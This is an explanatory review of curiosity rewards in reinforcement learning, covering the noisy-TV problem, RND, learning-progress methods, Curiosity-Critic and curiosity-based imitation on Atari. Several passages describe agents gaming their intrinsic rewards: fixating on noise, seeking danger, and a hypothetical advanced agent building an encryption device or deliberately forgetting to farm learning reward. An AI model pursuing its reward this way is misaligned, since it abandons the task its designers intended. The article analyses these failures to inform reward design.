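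So the same kind of reward can make an agent both avoid death and seek out danger. Seeking danger did little harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent already had its points, but it would be a problem in a machine that can break.

### Tasks that nobody arranged for a curious player

The link between novelty and success is weaker in more open-ended games. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared adults, children and learning agents in Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials and build tools. Agents trained on a reward designed for the game beat those trained on intrinsic rewards on most measures of exploration.

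The human players had no instructions about goals. Those who reached more varied situations tended to achieve more, but the average novelty of their individual actions did not correlate significantly with achievement. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can collect a lot of new information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions in Crafter have no effect.

In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) write that curiosity can replace the score entirely in simple environments like Atari but is not enough to complete more complex Game Boy games. They rewarded agents for reaching screens unlike any the agents had seen before, and the agents often learned a single route to one big change, such as entering a new map. A language model then used the most novel sequences to write guides to each game. With the guides, another agent completed 88 per cent of short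 tasks in Bomberman Pocket, up from 72 per cent, but its average over ten games rose only from 40.7 to 41.5 per cent, and its performance fell in some games. This is an indirect test of curiosity, since the language model may have drawn the wrong lessons from useful experience.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, partly outside games. It compares 24 intrinsic rewards in simulated physical tasks, such as making a two-legged body stand, walk or run, and in Craftax, a faster version of Crafter. While an agent explored for its intrinsic reward, a world model learned from the agent's experience. A separate policy then learned the task inside that model, using the task reward. The test therefore measures whether curious agents gather useful experience, not whether they do well at the task themselves.

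On the physical tasks, many of the methods matched an agent that had trained on the task from the start. In Craftax, the best method reached 51 per cent of such an agent's performance. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to the structure of the game, where progress means finding resources and combining them over long sequences. Moving in many different ways probably covers most of what walking requires, but an agent may explore Craftax widely without ever making a stone pickaxe. Rewards based on prediction error and related measures did best overall, and a simple prediction-error reward did particularly well in Craftax.

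Rewarding novelty can also lead an agent away from the only information worth having. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display of partly random digits and colours. If it skips the inspection, the display stays on. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent maximising surprise will always skip the inspection, however little it discounts the future. The display keeps producing surprises even though the agent already knows the rule behind them.

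Robotics researchers now plan for this kind of conflict. *Venture* (2026), which adds a novelty reward to the training of robot policies, warns that a robot could drop an object or leave its workspace simply because doing so is new. It therefore sets the average novelty reward for a whole attempt at a tenth of the reward for one success. *ContactExplorer* (2026) addresses the opposite problem in robot hands, which can find new positions around an object without touching it. It gives a novelty reward only when the fingers touch parts of the object in new combinations. This definition of novelty includes some of the task, much as a game designer builds the task into a level.

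## A television in a maze, and rewards for learning instead of surprise

Burda and colleagues never saw a curious agent get stuck on randomness in the games they studied. To show that it could happen, they built the noisy-TV thought experiment by putting a television in a maze, which slowed the agents down badly. Researchers have since looked for curiosity rewards that disappear in front of a television, usually by basing the reward on an estimate of whether the agent still has anything to learn there.

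### What happened in the maze

The maze is a 3D simulation with nine rooms. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal and can move forwards, look 15 degrees to the left or right, or do nothing. It receives a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a curiosity reward at every step.

Without the television, agents with only the task reward never found the goal. Agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time, whether that reward used inverse-model or random features.

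Burda and colleagues then added the television and an action that switches it to a random channel. The agents learned far more slowly with both kinds of features. Inverse-model features probably gave no protection against the noise because the agent's own actions cause it. After very long training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

### Why noise pays

Suppose the television changes a single feature, which becomes +1 or −1 with equal probability each time the agent presses the button. The forward model can do no better than predict 0. ICM's reward is half the squared error, so with η at 1 the agent receives

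½ × (1 − 0)² = ½ × (−1 − 0)² = 0.5

at every step, however long the model trains. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that keeps pressing the button has a return of 0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 50. If the goal is 100 steps away and reaching it ends the episode, its reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Designers can shrink the curiosity reward by multiplying it by a small number, such as the 0.01 that Burda and colleagues used in tests on Atari games with sparse rewards. That would reduce the television's value to 0.5, which is still more than the goal's 0.37. The goal would be worth more if it were fewer than 69 steps away, or if the multiplier were below about 0.007. Whether a television traps an agent therefore depends on the distance to the goal and the size of the multiplier, which have nothing to do with how interesting the television is.

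A smaller multiplier on the curiosity reward doesn't help an agent that has never reached the goal. Every task reward it has seen is 0, so it can only compare curiosity rewards, and multiplying them all by 0.01 still leaves the television's the largest. The agent has to find the goal by chance, or early on, while unfamiliar rooms still produce larger prediction errors than the television. This may be why only some of the agents in the maze recovered.

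### Four reasons for a wrong prediction

In the paper that introduced RND, Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a model's prediction can be wrong:

- The model has trained on too few similar examples, as with a room the agent has never entered.
- The outcome is random, as with the television.
- The model is unable to represent the answer, because it lacks some necessary information or because the network is too simple.
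- A good solution exists within the network's reach, but training fails to find it.

A curiosity bonus should reward only errors that come from too few examples, because those are the errors that exploring can remove. In practice, the agent receives a single number that combines all four kinds of error. An agent can also get stuck in a world with no randomness. If two corridors look identical but lead to different rooms, a model that sees only the current picture will keep mispredicting which room comes next, and the agent will keep collecting reward at the end of the corridor.

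### Predicting something that is never random

RND, the novelty reward from Montezuma's Revenge, doesn't ask the agent to predict what will come next. With x for the screen that has just appeared, f for the fixed random network and f̂ for the network that copies it, the formula is

reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

RND removes two of the unwanted sources of error, randomness and an inadequate model, because f is not random and designers can choose an f that f̂ is able to copy. Training can still fail to make f̂ match f.

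Suppose the television has 30 channels, each showing a still picture. A forward model can never predict which picture will come next. But once f̂ has trained on all 30 pictures, it can copy the output of f for each of them, and changing channels no longer brings any reward.

Burda and colleagues used handwritten digits to check that the copying error measures novelty. They trained f̂ on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the lower the error on new examples of it. In theory, a perfect training method could turn f̂ into an exact copy of f, and then even unseen screens would give no reward, but ordinary training didn't generalise that far.

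The method fails when noisy pictures don't repeat. A screen of 200 pixels, each black or white at random, can show 2²⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10⁶⁰, so every picture is effectively new. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested this case in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell shows a pattern of 200 pixels, which is fixed in one half of the grid and changes at random on every visit in the other. While the agent walks around, a world model learns to predict the pattern in each cell.

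An agent with an RND reward for unfamiliar patterns drifted into the random half. After 35,000 steps, its world model had an average error of 6.84 on the fixed patterns, compared with 2.35 for an agent that walked at random. When Bhaskara and Wang gave RND the agent's position instead of the pattern, the error fell to 2.22, because positions do repeat. RND's resistance to noise therefore depends on whether its input contains the noise.

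Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, found a milder version of the problem. Their maze has four rooms, with the start in the top left and the goal in the bottom right. In the bottom-left room, one number in the agent's observation changes at random at every step. They compared two agents. One received a task reward and an RND reward. The other, a goal-conditioned agent, received no reward from the environment. It was told which state to reach, and it moved towards states whose learned features were similar to those of the goal state.

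The RND agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal, but it still usually completed the task. Without noise, the RND agent succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts and the goal-conditioned agent in 98 per cent. Noise lowered these rates by about 11 and 8 per cent, respectively. The two agents learn in quite different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RND, but it does show that an agent can waste a lot of time and still have a high success rate.

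### Comparing models and estimating noise

Another approach keeps the forward model but doesn't compare its prediction with what happened. In 2019, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed training several forward models and rewarding the agent where they disagree. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write this reward as the variance of the predictions:

reward = Varᵢ[fᵢ(s, a)]

Here fᵢ is the i-th model. If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a feature behind an unopened door, the variance is 0.06. After the models train on the door, their predictions match, so the reward is 0. Their predictions for the television should also converge, because the best prediction of a random +1 or −1 is 0.

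Until then, the models can disagree about pure noise. A model that has seen only four presses of the button will tend to predict the average of those four outcomes, which has a variance of 0.25. After 100 presses, the variance of the average is 0.01. If each model trains on its own sample of presses, the television's reward fades gradually, and the agent may spend a long time at the television before the reward is gone. The method also takes a lot of compute because, as Bhaskara and Wang point out, it has to train and run several world models instead of one.

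Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggested a cheaper method in 2022, the aleatoric mapping agent (AMA). It uses a single network with two outputs: a prediction of the next state, f(s, a), and an estimate of how much noise to expect, Σ(s, a). The reward is the prediction error minus the noise:

reward = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² − λΣ(s, a)

At the television, the squared error is always 1. If the network correctly estimates the variance as 1, and λ is 1, the reward is 0. But if the estimate is too low, the agent still gets a reward for watching the television. If the estimate includes error that the network could reduce by learning, it cancels the reward for places worth exploring.

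Hou and colleagues measured how long the correction takes to work, again using handwritten digits. In some examples, a picture of a 0 always leads to the same picture. In others, a picture of a 1 leads to a random digit between 2 and 9. AMA's reward took about 400 training steps to reach zero for both kinds. Before that, the rewards differed, and Hou and colleagues conclude that an agent would have preferred the random examples for a while. Their own method took about 150 steps and treated both kinds alike from the start.

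### Learning Progress Monitoring

That method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), returns to Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy of rewarding improvement in the predictions. Such rewards are easy to get wrong, and in 2018 Burda and colleagues still considered that they needed too much computation for large experiments.

The simplest version rewards the agent for the drop in the model's error on an outcome after the model trains on that same outcome. This overstates what the model has learned. Suppose the prediction at the television is 0, the outcome is +1, and training moves the prediction to 0.1. The error falls from 1 to 0.9, so the agent gets a reward of 0.1, although the next press is no easier to predict. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, an agent with this reward did much better than one rewarded for raw error, but worse on average than a random walk.

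LPM needs two networks. It tests each new version of the model on outcomes that version hasn't trained on yet, and compares the error with what the previous version's error would have been on average.

The dynamics model f predicts the next observation from the current observation o and the action a. It trains at regular intervals on the agent's stored experience. At each step, the agent computes the logarithm of the model's mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences over all the numbers in the observation:

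ε = log MSE(actual observation, predicted observation)

The error model g predicts this logarithm from o and a. It trains on a queue of recent errors, which come from the dynamics model as it was before its latest update. So g(o, a) estimates how wrong the previous version would have been in this situation. The reward is the difference:

reward = g(o, a) − ε

The LPM reward stays at 0 until the queue is full. When a task has its own reward, the agent adds the weighted LPM reward to it.

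If the previous version had a mean squared error of 0.25 at a corner and the new version has 0.05, the reward is log 0.25 − log 0.05 = 1.61. When training stops reducing the error, the reward falls to 0. At the television, the squared error is 1 before and after every update, so once g has learned this, the reward is log 1 − log 1 = 0. With more varied noise, individual rewards would be above or below zero but roughly cancel out.

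The logarithm makes the reward depend on the ratio of the two errors. Reducing an error from 0.0005 to 0.0001 also earns 1.61, although the model was already almost right. An agent could therefore earn a lot of reward by improving predictions that were good enough.

### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues support LPM with a theorem about information gain, which measures how much some data D change a learner's beliefs. Here the beliefs are about the right values for the dynamics model's weights, θ. Before seeing D, the learner assigns a probability to every possible θ, called the prior. Afterwards it has a new set of probabilities, called the posterior. The information gain is

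IG = E_posterior[log p(D | θ)] − log p(D)

where E means an average, p(D | θ) is the probability of the data for given weights, and p(D) is the average of that probability over the prior. IG is never negative, and it is zero when the data leave the beliefs unchanged.

The theorem uses an idealised version of the reward,

r = E_prior[log MSE(θ)] − log MSE(θ_D)

where θ_D stands for the weights after training. These must fit the data at least as well as the posterior does on average. The theorem also assumes that the probability of the data depends on the weights only through the mean squared error:

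log p(D | θ) = −c log MSE(θ) + constant, with c > 0

Under these assumptions, r is at least IG/c. Substituting the assumption into the definition of r shows that c × r equals log p(D | θ_D) minus the prior average of log p(D | θ). By the choice of θ_D, log p(D | θ_D) is at least the posterior average in the formula for IG. The prior average is at most log p(D), because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. So c × r is at least IG.

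Therefore, if the reward is zero, the information gain is also zero. Hou and colleagues also prove the converse, that the reward is zero if the model learns nothing from the data. A second theorem justifies the error model. If the agent compared the new model with a single earlier one instead of an average, the reward could be negative even when the model had learned something.

Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem's inequality only guarantees that the reward is large when the information gain is large. A small information gain could still come with a large reward. The algorithm also approximates the average over the prior with a network trained on recent errors.

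The most important assumption is that every observation contains Gaussian noise of the same size, which Hou and colleagues use to justify the formula for log p(D | θ). A noisy television makes the noise much larger in one place than elsewhere, so the assumption excludes the case that LPM is designed for. They acknowledge that it is hard to say how well the theorems hold without this assumption. The evidence that LPM works with noisy televisions therefore has to come from experiments.

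### LPM in a valley, a maze and Atari games

The clearest comparison uses MountainCar, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra action that freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of bins visited, averaged over five runs, and the relative drop caused by the noise.

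| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |
| Inverse-model curiosity, as in ICM | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |

Adding noise cut inverse-model curiosity's exploration from almost everything to almost nothing. This would happen if the agent kept choosing the noisy action, since the car doesn't move during that action. LPM's exploration fell the least, but without noise it had explored less than two of the other methods. Its lead over disagreement between models with noise is also uncertain, because the standard deviation across LPM's runs was 14.6 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the two methods.

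In a 3D maze with 2,176 positions, LPM explored more than the other methods when a wall showed random pixels (1,434 positions) and when doing nothing brought up a random photograph (1,340). Without either kind of noise, a method that rewards distance from states already visited in the same episode explored the most (1,276).

The Atari tests included a task reward. Hou and colleagues added two idle actions to each game, and in the noisy versions these replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM scored highest in four of six comparisons. With noise, its score fell by 3.9 per cent in Space Invaders and 4.7 per cent in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that scored highest in the normal version of Space Invaders scored zero in the noisy one.

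In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. LPM's reward shrank as the agent ran out of things to learn, then rose sharply when the agent entered a new part of the game. So the reward can recover from near zero, which matters because long familiar stretches separate the game's new rooms.

### Subtracting the error that will remain

LPM rewards progress that the model has just made. Bhaskara and Wang's method, Curiosity-Critic, rewards progress that it could still make:

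reward = current error − estimated error at the end of training

They derive this from a more ambitious reward, which is how much each training step reduces the model's error on everything the agent has visited so far. Computing that directly would mean testing the model on the agent's whole history at every step, but most of the terms cancel when the rewards are added up. Suppose the model's error on one visit is 5 at first, later 3, and finally 2. The improvements are 2 and 1, and their sum is 5 − 2. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, each visit contributes the model's error at the time of the visit minus its error on that visit at the end.

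That final error lies in the future, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After the world model has trained on an outcome, the critic learns to predict the remaining error. Any single error is unreliable, but the critic averages over many visits and similar cells. Its task is also easier than the world model's, because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict. If it underestimates the noise at the television, the reward there stays high and the agent keeps coming back, which gives the critic the data to correct its estimate.

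The older rewards are versions of this formula with different estimates of the final error. ICM's reward comes from assuming that every error will eventually fall to zero, while the simple before-and-after reward uses the error immediately after one training step.

The table gives the world model's average error on the fixed patterns after 35,000 steps in the 900-cell grid, so lower is better.

| Reward | Final error |
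|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| RND on positions | 2.22 |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 |
| Error before minus error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| RND on patterns | 6.84 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |

The critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5 per cent of the true noise level by step 400. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 70.9 per cent of its time in the half with fixed patterns, compared with 42.6 per cent for the random walk. An agent that knew the true noise level spent 95.3 per cent of its time there.

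Bhaskara and Wang tested Curiosity-Critic only in this grid, where half the world is pure noise and a random walk easily reaches the other half. They didn't compare it with LPM or with disagreement between models. The results show that a learned estimate of the noise can work quickly in a small world, but not how well it would work with camera images or Atari screens.

Both LPM and Curiosity-Critic treat anything the agent's model fails to learn as if it were noise. Bhaskara and Wang see this as an efficient use of a limited network. But if the route to the goal passes through something too complicated for the model to learn, the agent has little reason to keep trying.

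### Learnable but irrelevant

These methods are meant to reward an agent only for what it can learn, whether or not that matters for the task. If the television in the maze showed the same long film over and over, an agent rewarded for learning progress could earn reward by watching until it could predict every scene.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested a version of this with RND. They gave their four-room maze a third dimension, height, with no walls to block the agent. The start and the goal were both at height zero, so the agent never needed to leave that level. The RND agent still visited about 65 per cent of the 1,331 cells, compared with 40 per cent for the goal-conditioned agent. Filtering out noise wouldn't have helped, because there was none. The goal-conditioned agent wasted less effort because it had information about the task.

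This kind of distraction is limited in a maze, because the agent eventually runs out of new cells and the film runs out of new scenes. A more capable agent might be able to create new things to learn whenever it ran out.

### Puzzles that an agent makes for itself

Schmidhuber developed the idea of learning progress into a broader theory in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). The theory measures learning by how much shorter an observer's description of its data becomes. For example, a row of a million ones takes a million bits to store digit by digit, but the description "a million ones" is much shorter. Data become interesting when the observer discovers a regularity that lets it describe them in fewer bits. The interest is temporary because the observer can discover each regularity only once.

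Pure noise is uninteresting in this theory because nobody can compress it, and so is a dark room, because the observer can already compress it completely. Schmidhuber used the dark room example at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to live coverage in The New Atlantis (2009), he explained science and art as ways of discovering how to compress more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected during the questions afterwards. He agreed that science improves compression, but argued that an agent could do far better by building a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Yudkowsky (2016) told this story in *The AI Alignment Problem*, a lecture at Stanford, as an example of how hard it is to foresee what maximises a goal. The transcript, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*,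 includes the counterexample.

Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the result looks random, and the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can store just the key, a short decryption program and the words "a million ones". This saves almost a million bits at once, and the device can start again with a new key. The device has to choose the keys itself, because an agent that already knew the key would have nothing to discover.

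The objection seems to succeed against the theory as Schmidhuber states it. He defines curiosity as a desire to "create or discover" data with regularities the observer doesn't yet know, so data that the agent produces itself can count. He also requires the data to be "non-random" and "non-arbitrary", so he could reply that an encrypted row of ones is arbitrary. But a reward that only counts the bits saved can't exclude it.

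In the recent paper *Position*, Schmidhuber and Herrmann define interestingness as the future compression progress that an observer can expect from engaging further with something. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) treat it as a way for self-improving systems to identify tasks or data likely to lead to progress. An agent that owned Yudkowsky's device could expect the same large saving from every new key, so the device would remain interesting under this definition too.

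How much the objection matters depends on what the reward is for. Yudkowsky recalls Schmidhuber proposing compression progress as the only goal an advanced AI would need. An agent with only that goal would have no reason to switch the device off. The 2008 paper, however, presents compression progress as an explanation of curiosity, beauty and art, and an observer can be curious while also wanting other things. If designers add a learning reward to a task reward, the device competes with the task as the television competes with the goal in the maze, and the outcome again depends on how the two rewards are weighted.

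An agent may also be able to keep earning rewards for progress without cryptography, by forgetting what it has learned. Neural networks often get worse at old material while they train on new material, and Bhaskara and Wang point out that rewards based only on the current step ignore this loss. An agent could stay out of a room until its model had forgotten it, then return and earn a reward for learning it again. Bhaskara and Wang derive Curiosity-Critic from a reward that would discourage this. That reward counts the model's errors on everything the agent has visited, so forgetting lowers it.

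## Atari games learned from one life of demonstration

In the experiments so far, the prediction model kept learning while the agent explored, so the agent gradually stopped earning reward for visiting familiar places. In *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model*, Yu, Lyu and Tsang (2020) instead trained a model on a short recording of an expert playing an Atari game, then stopped the model's training. They rewarded a new agent for reaching situations that the model predicted badly, and presented this as a way to imitate the expert. Their agents often scored more than the expert, although the training procedure should make the reward lowest for doing what the expert did.

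### Training on a recording, then freezing the model

The simpler version is curiosity-driven imitation learning (CDIL), which Yu and colleagues used as a baseline for their own method. It applies ICM to a recording in four steps:

1. Record an expert until it loses its first life. Each recorded step consists of a state, the expert's action and the next state.
2. Train ICM on these steps, so that its inverse model learns to identify the expert's actions and its forward model learns to predict their results.
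3. Stop training ICM.
4. Let a new agent play the game. At each step, the forward model predicts what the agent's action will lead to, and its squared error is the agent's only reward.

The agent learns from this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. It never receives the game score and is not trained to copy the expert's actions. The recording affects the agent only through the frozen model's errors.

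The researchers' own method, generative intrinsic reward driven imitation learning (GIRIL), follows the same steps but replaces ICM with a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns the state s and the next state s′ into a short code z, and its decoder is trained to rebuild s′ from s and z. Since the decoder already has s, the code only has to describe what changed, which depends partly on the player's action. The encoder therefore works like ICM's inverse model and the decoder like its forward model.

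Yu and colleagues train the two networks to maximise

L = E[log p(s′ | z, s)] − KL(q(z | s, s′) ‖ p(z | s)) − α KL(q(â | s, s′) ‖ π_E(a | s))

Here q is the encoder's distribution, and p(s′ | z, s) is the probability the decoder gives to the next state. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same.

- **Rebuilding the next state:** L rises when the decoder gives a high probability to the next state in the recording.
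- **Keeping the code simple:** L falls when the codes differ from what one would expect from s alone. This discourages the encoder from packing the whole of s′ into the code.
- **Matching the expert's action:** â is the code after a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. π_E is the expert's policy. L falls when the probabilities in â differ from the expert's choice of action, and α sets how much this matters.

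If the code could mean anything, the decoder might not know what to do with a real action. The last part of L makes the code look like an action, so that after training the researchers can give the decoder the agent's own action instead of a code. The decoder then predicts ŝ′, and the reward is

r = λ ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

where λ is a positive constant. This formula compares states, which in Atari means screens, whereas ICM compares features. GIRIL therefore doesn't have ICM's filter against movement that the agent can't control.

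### The sampled action that the main results leave out

GIRIL can also mix the agent's action with the encoder's guess at it. The decoder's input is

β × a + (1 − β) × softmax(z)

where a is the agent's action, written as a list with a 1 for the chosen button and 0 for the others. Suppose a game has three actions and the agent moves right, which gives (0, 1, 0). The encoder looks at the two screens and produces a code that becomes (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). With β at 0.5, the decoder receives (0.05, 0.85, 0.1).

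The encoder samples z from a distribution, so the same move can produce a different code and reward each time. Each value of β also gives a different reward function. Yu and colleagues therefore describe GIRIL as generating a "family" of intrinsic rewards, and they call the resulting "sampling-based self-supervised exploration" the key to beating the expert.

But Yu and colleagues obtained GIRIL's main Atari scores with β at 1. The decoder then receives only the agent's real action, and the random code isn't used to compute the reward, so those scores can't be evidence that sampling the code helps an agent explore. At this setting, GIRIL differs from CDIL mainly in how its model learns and what it predicts.

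Lower values of β also make the reward harder to interpret. The encoder computes z from the next state, so z gives the decoder some information about the state it has to predict. With β at 0, the reward would measure how badly the decoder rebuilds a screen that the encoder received as input, which isn't quite the same as surprise.

### The case for curiosity as an imitation reward

Yu and colleagues start from two problems. Designers often can't write a good reward by hand for a complex environment, and a recording of one life contains so few states that behavioural cloning soon runs into situations the recording doesn't cover. GAIL lets the agent practise, but Yu and colleagues object that it doesn't model how the game works and still assumes that the expert's choice of action in each state is reliable.

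Their alternative is to use the recording to learn a model of how actions change the screen, and then to reward exploration beyond the recording. To outperform the expert, the agent has to reach more states than the recording contains, and a curiosity reward encourages that. They argue that a more accurate model makes the curiosity reward more reliable and so improves play. According to the paper's abstract, the agent receives both the "intrinsic intention of the demonstrator" and a better ability to explore.

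The exploration half of this argument is plausible, since an agent that only copies an expert can't beat that expert at the game. The claim about intention is much harder to accept. A forward model learns what happens when someone presses a button in a given situation, which is a fact about the game and doesn't depend on what the player wanted. If one player fires at an alien to score points and another fires by accident, the model learns from both recordings that a shot moves up the screen.

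GIRIL's encoder, which learns to match the expert's action, is the part of the method most closely connected to the player's choices. But with β at 1, the reward calculation doesn't use the encoder's output, which affects the reward only through what the decoder learned from it during training.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a reward that expresses an expert's intention should be higher for the expert's behaviour than for the alternatives. A reward for prediction error should fail this test, because its model was trained to minimise the errors on the expert's own steps.

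### Six games

Yu and colleagues tested the methods on Space Invaders, Beam Rider, Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Kung Fu Master. For each game, the agents had one recording that ended when the expert lost its first life. The shortest recording, from Seaquest, had 562 steps, and the longest, from Beam Rider, had 1,875. Each agent then trained for 50 million steps, which in Seaquest is about 89,000 for every recorded step. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds.

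The table gives the average scores. "Recorded life" is the expert's score when the recording stops, and "expert" is its average score over a full game with all lives.

| Game | Recorded life | Expert | CDIL | GIRIL | VAIL | GAIL | Cloning | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 600 | 734 | 669 | 993 | 549 | 228 | 186 | 152 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 2,448 | 2,557 | 3,202 | 2,864 | 286 | 475 | 379 |
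| Breakout | 305 | 346 | 369 | 427 | 36 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Q\*bert | 8,150 | 13,442 | 30,071 | 42,706 | 10,862 | 8,737 | 298 | 160 |
| Seaquest | 440 | 1,899 | 898 | 2,022 | 313 | 0 | 155 | 76 |
| Kung Fu Master | 6,500 | 23,489 | 17,292 | 23,544 | 24,616 | 1,325 | 45 | 414 |

CDIL outscored the recorded life in all six games and the expert in three. GIRIL outscored the expert in all six, although its lead in Kung Fu Master was only 55 points. In Q\*bert, GIRIL scored more than five times as much as the recorded life and more than three times as much as the expert.

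The methods that try to resemble the expert mostly did worse. Behavioural cloning and GAIL each scored below random play in two games. VAIL did much better and beat every other method in Kung Fu Master, but almost completely failed in Breakout.

These scores are high, and CDIL and GIRIL clearly learned something useful. Several details make the comparisons less impressive, though.

The expert's average over a full game is a fairer standard than the score from the recorded life, which an agent with more lives can easily beat. Seaquest, Q\*bert and Kung Fu Master each give the player four lives. If the agents' scores come from whole games, as the expert's do, an agent that repeated the recorded life four times would score 1,760 in Seaquest, about twice CDIL's score, and 26,000 in Kung Fu Master, more than any method in the table.

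The expert may not have been very strong. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, a 2025 follow-up whose authors include Yu and Tsang, the expert was a PPO agent trained on the game's reward for 10 million steps. If the expert in the 2020 experiments had the same training, the imitating agents practised for five times as long as the expert.

GIRIL's Seaquest result also depends on how the researchers scaled the reward. In the other five games, they standardised it, which keeps its size within a steady range during training. In Seaquest, GIRIL scored 2,022 points with the unstandardised reward but 732 with the standardised one, which is less than half the expert's score and below CDIL's 898. This weakens the claim that GIRIL beats the expert in every game, since with the standardised reward throughout, it would have beaten the expert in five of the six.

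The ranking in Q\*bert is uncertain too. VAIL, which rewards the agent for resembling the expert, reached 54,247 points at another setting, well above GIRIL's 42,706. Both scores are several times the expert's, so a very high score in Q\*bert doesn't show that the curiosity reward was responsible.

### Familiar to the expert, not to the agent

CDIL and GIRIL train the model only on the recording and then freeze it, which changes what the curiosity reward does. The model's error at a given step depends on how well the recording prepared it for that step, and the agent's own visits don't affect it.

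Suppose an expert walks down a corridor, and a model trained on the recording has an error of 0.01 on each step the expert took and 0.5 on every other step. With λ at 1 and no discounting, ten steps along the expert's path earn

10 × 0.01 = 0.1

and ten steps off the path earn

10 × 0.5 = 5

An agent that leaves the path through a side door earns 50 times as much per step as one that stays on it. It can walk in circles in the side room and earn the same amount on every lap. At 0.5 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. Changing λ doesn't help, because it multiplies the rewards on and off the path by the same number.

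These numbers are invented, and the conclusion is inferred from the training procedure, not from measured errors in Atari. A real model may predict some unfamiliar steps well. For example, if it has learned to copy the parts of the screen that don't move, it will make only small errors on any still screen. It may also predict some of the expert's own steps badly, if they involve random events or a lot of movement. But training reduces the error on the recorded steps and doesn't control it elsewhere, so we should expect the reward to be lower, on average, on the expert's path than off it.

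Yu and colleagues describe curiosity as exploring actions that reduce uncertainty about what will happen next. This fits the original ICM well, because visiting an unpredictable place gives the forward model new data. It doesn't fit a frozen model, whose uncertainty stays the same however often the agent visits such a place. The agent then has a fixed preference for whatever the model can't predict.

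One advantage of a fixed reward is that it doesn't fade as situations become familiar, so PPO can keep improving the same behaviour for all 50 million steps. Ordinary curiosity rewards change throughout training, and the Mario agent's policy got worse once its reward had almost disappeared. A fixed reward could produce high scores in a game where the unpredictable situations happen to be good ones.

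The disadvantage of freezing the model is that the noisy-TV problem extends to things that aren't random. If a television repeats the same short film, an ordinary curious agent eventually learns to predict it, and the reward fades. But if the film isn't in the recording, the frozen model never learns it, and each showing brings the same reward. Remedies based on learning progress can't help either, since the frozen model makes no progress.

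### How leaving the expert's path could still raise the score

Removing the side doors from the corridor changes what the agent learns. If the only unfamiliar place lies beyond the spot where the recording stopped, the agent has to walk the expert's route to reach it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ten familiar steps earn about 0.1, and an endless supply of unfamiliar steps after them is worth about

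0.99¹⁰ × 50 = 45

The agent would follow the expert for ten steps and then keep going. It would look like a good imitator that had learned to go further, but the reward would give it no reason to follow the expert except to get past the recorded part.

Atari games may work similarly. A recording of one life shows the opening of a game and stops at the first death. Later stages can have new enemies, colours or arrangements, which the model should predict less well. An agent rewarded for large prediction errors would then get more reward by going past the opening, which in most games also scores points. Losing would send it back to the opening, where the model's errors are smallest.

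On this account, the recording helps by marking the part of the game that the expert reached, rather than by teaching the agent what the expert intended. The reward then encourages the agent to go beyond that part. A better expert would survive longer and so mark a larger part. But the account depends on novelty and score coinciding, as they often do in games. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* attributes its gains partly to this alignment between the task reward and seeking novelty.

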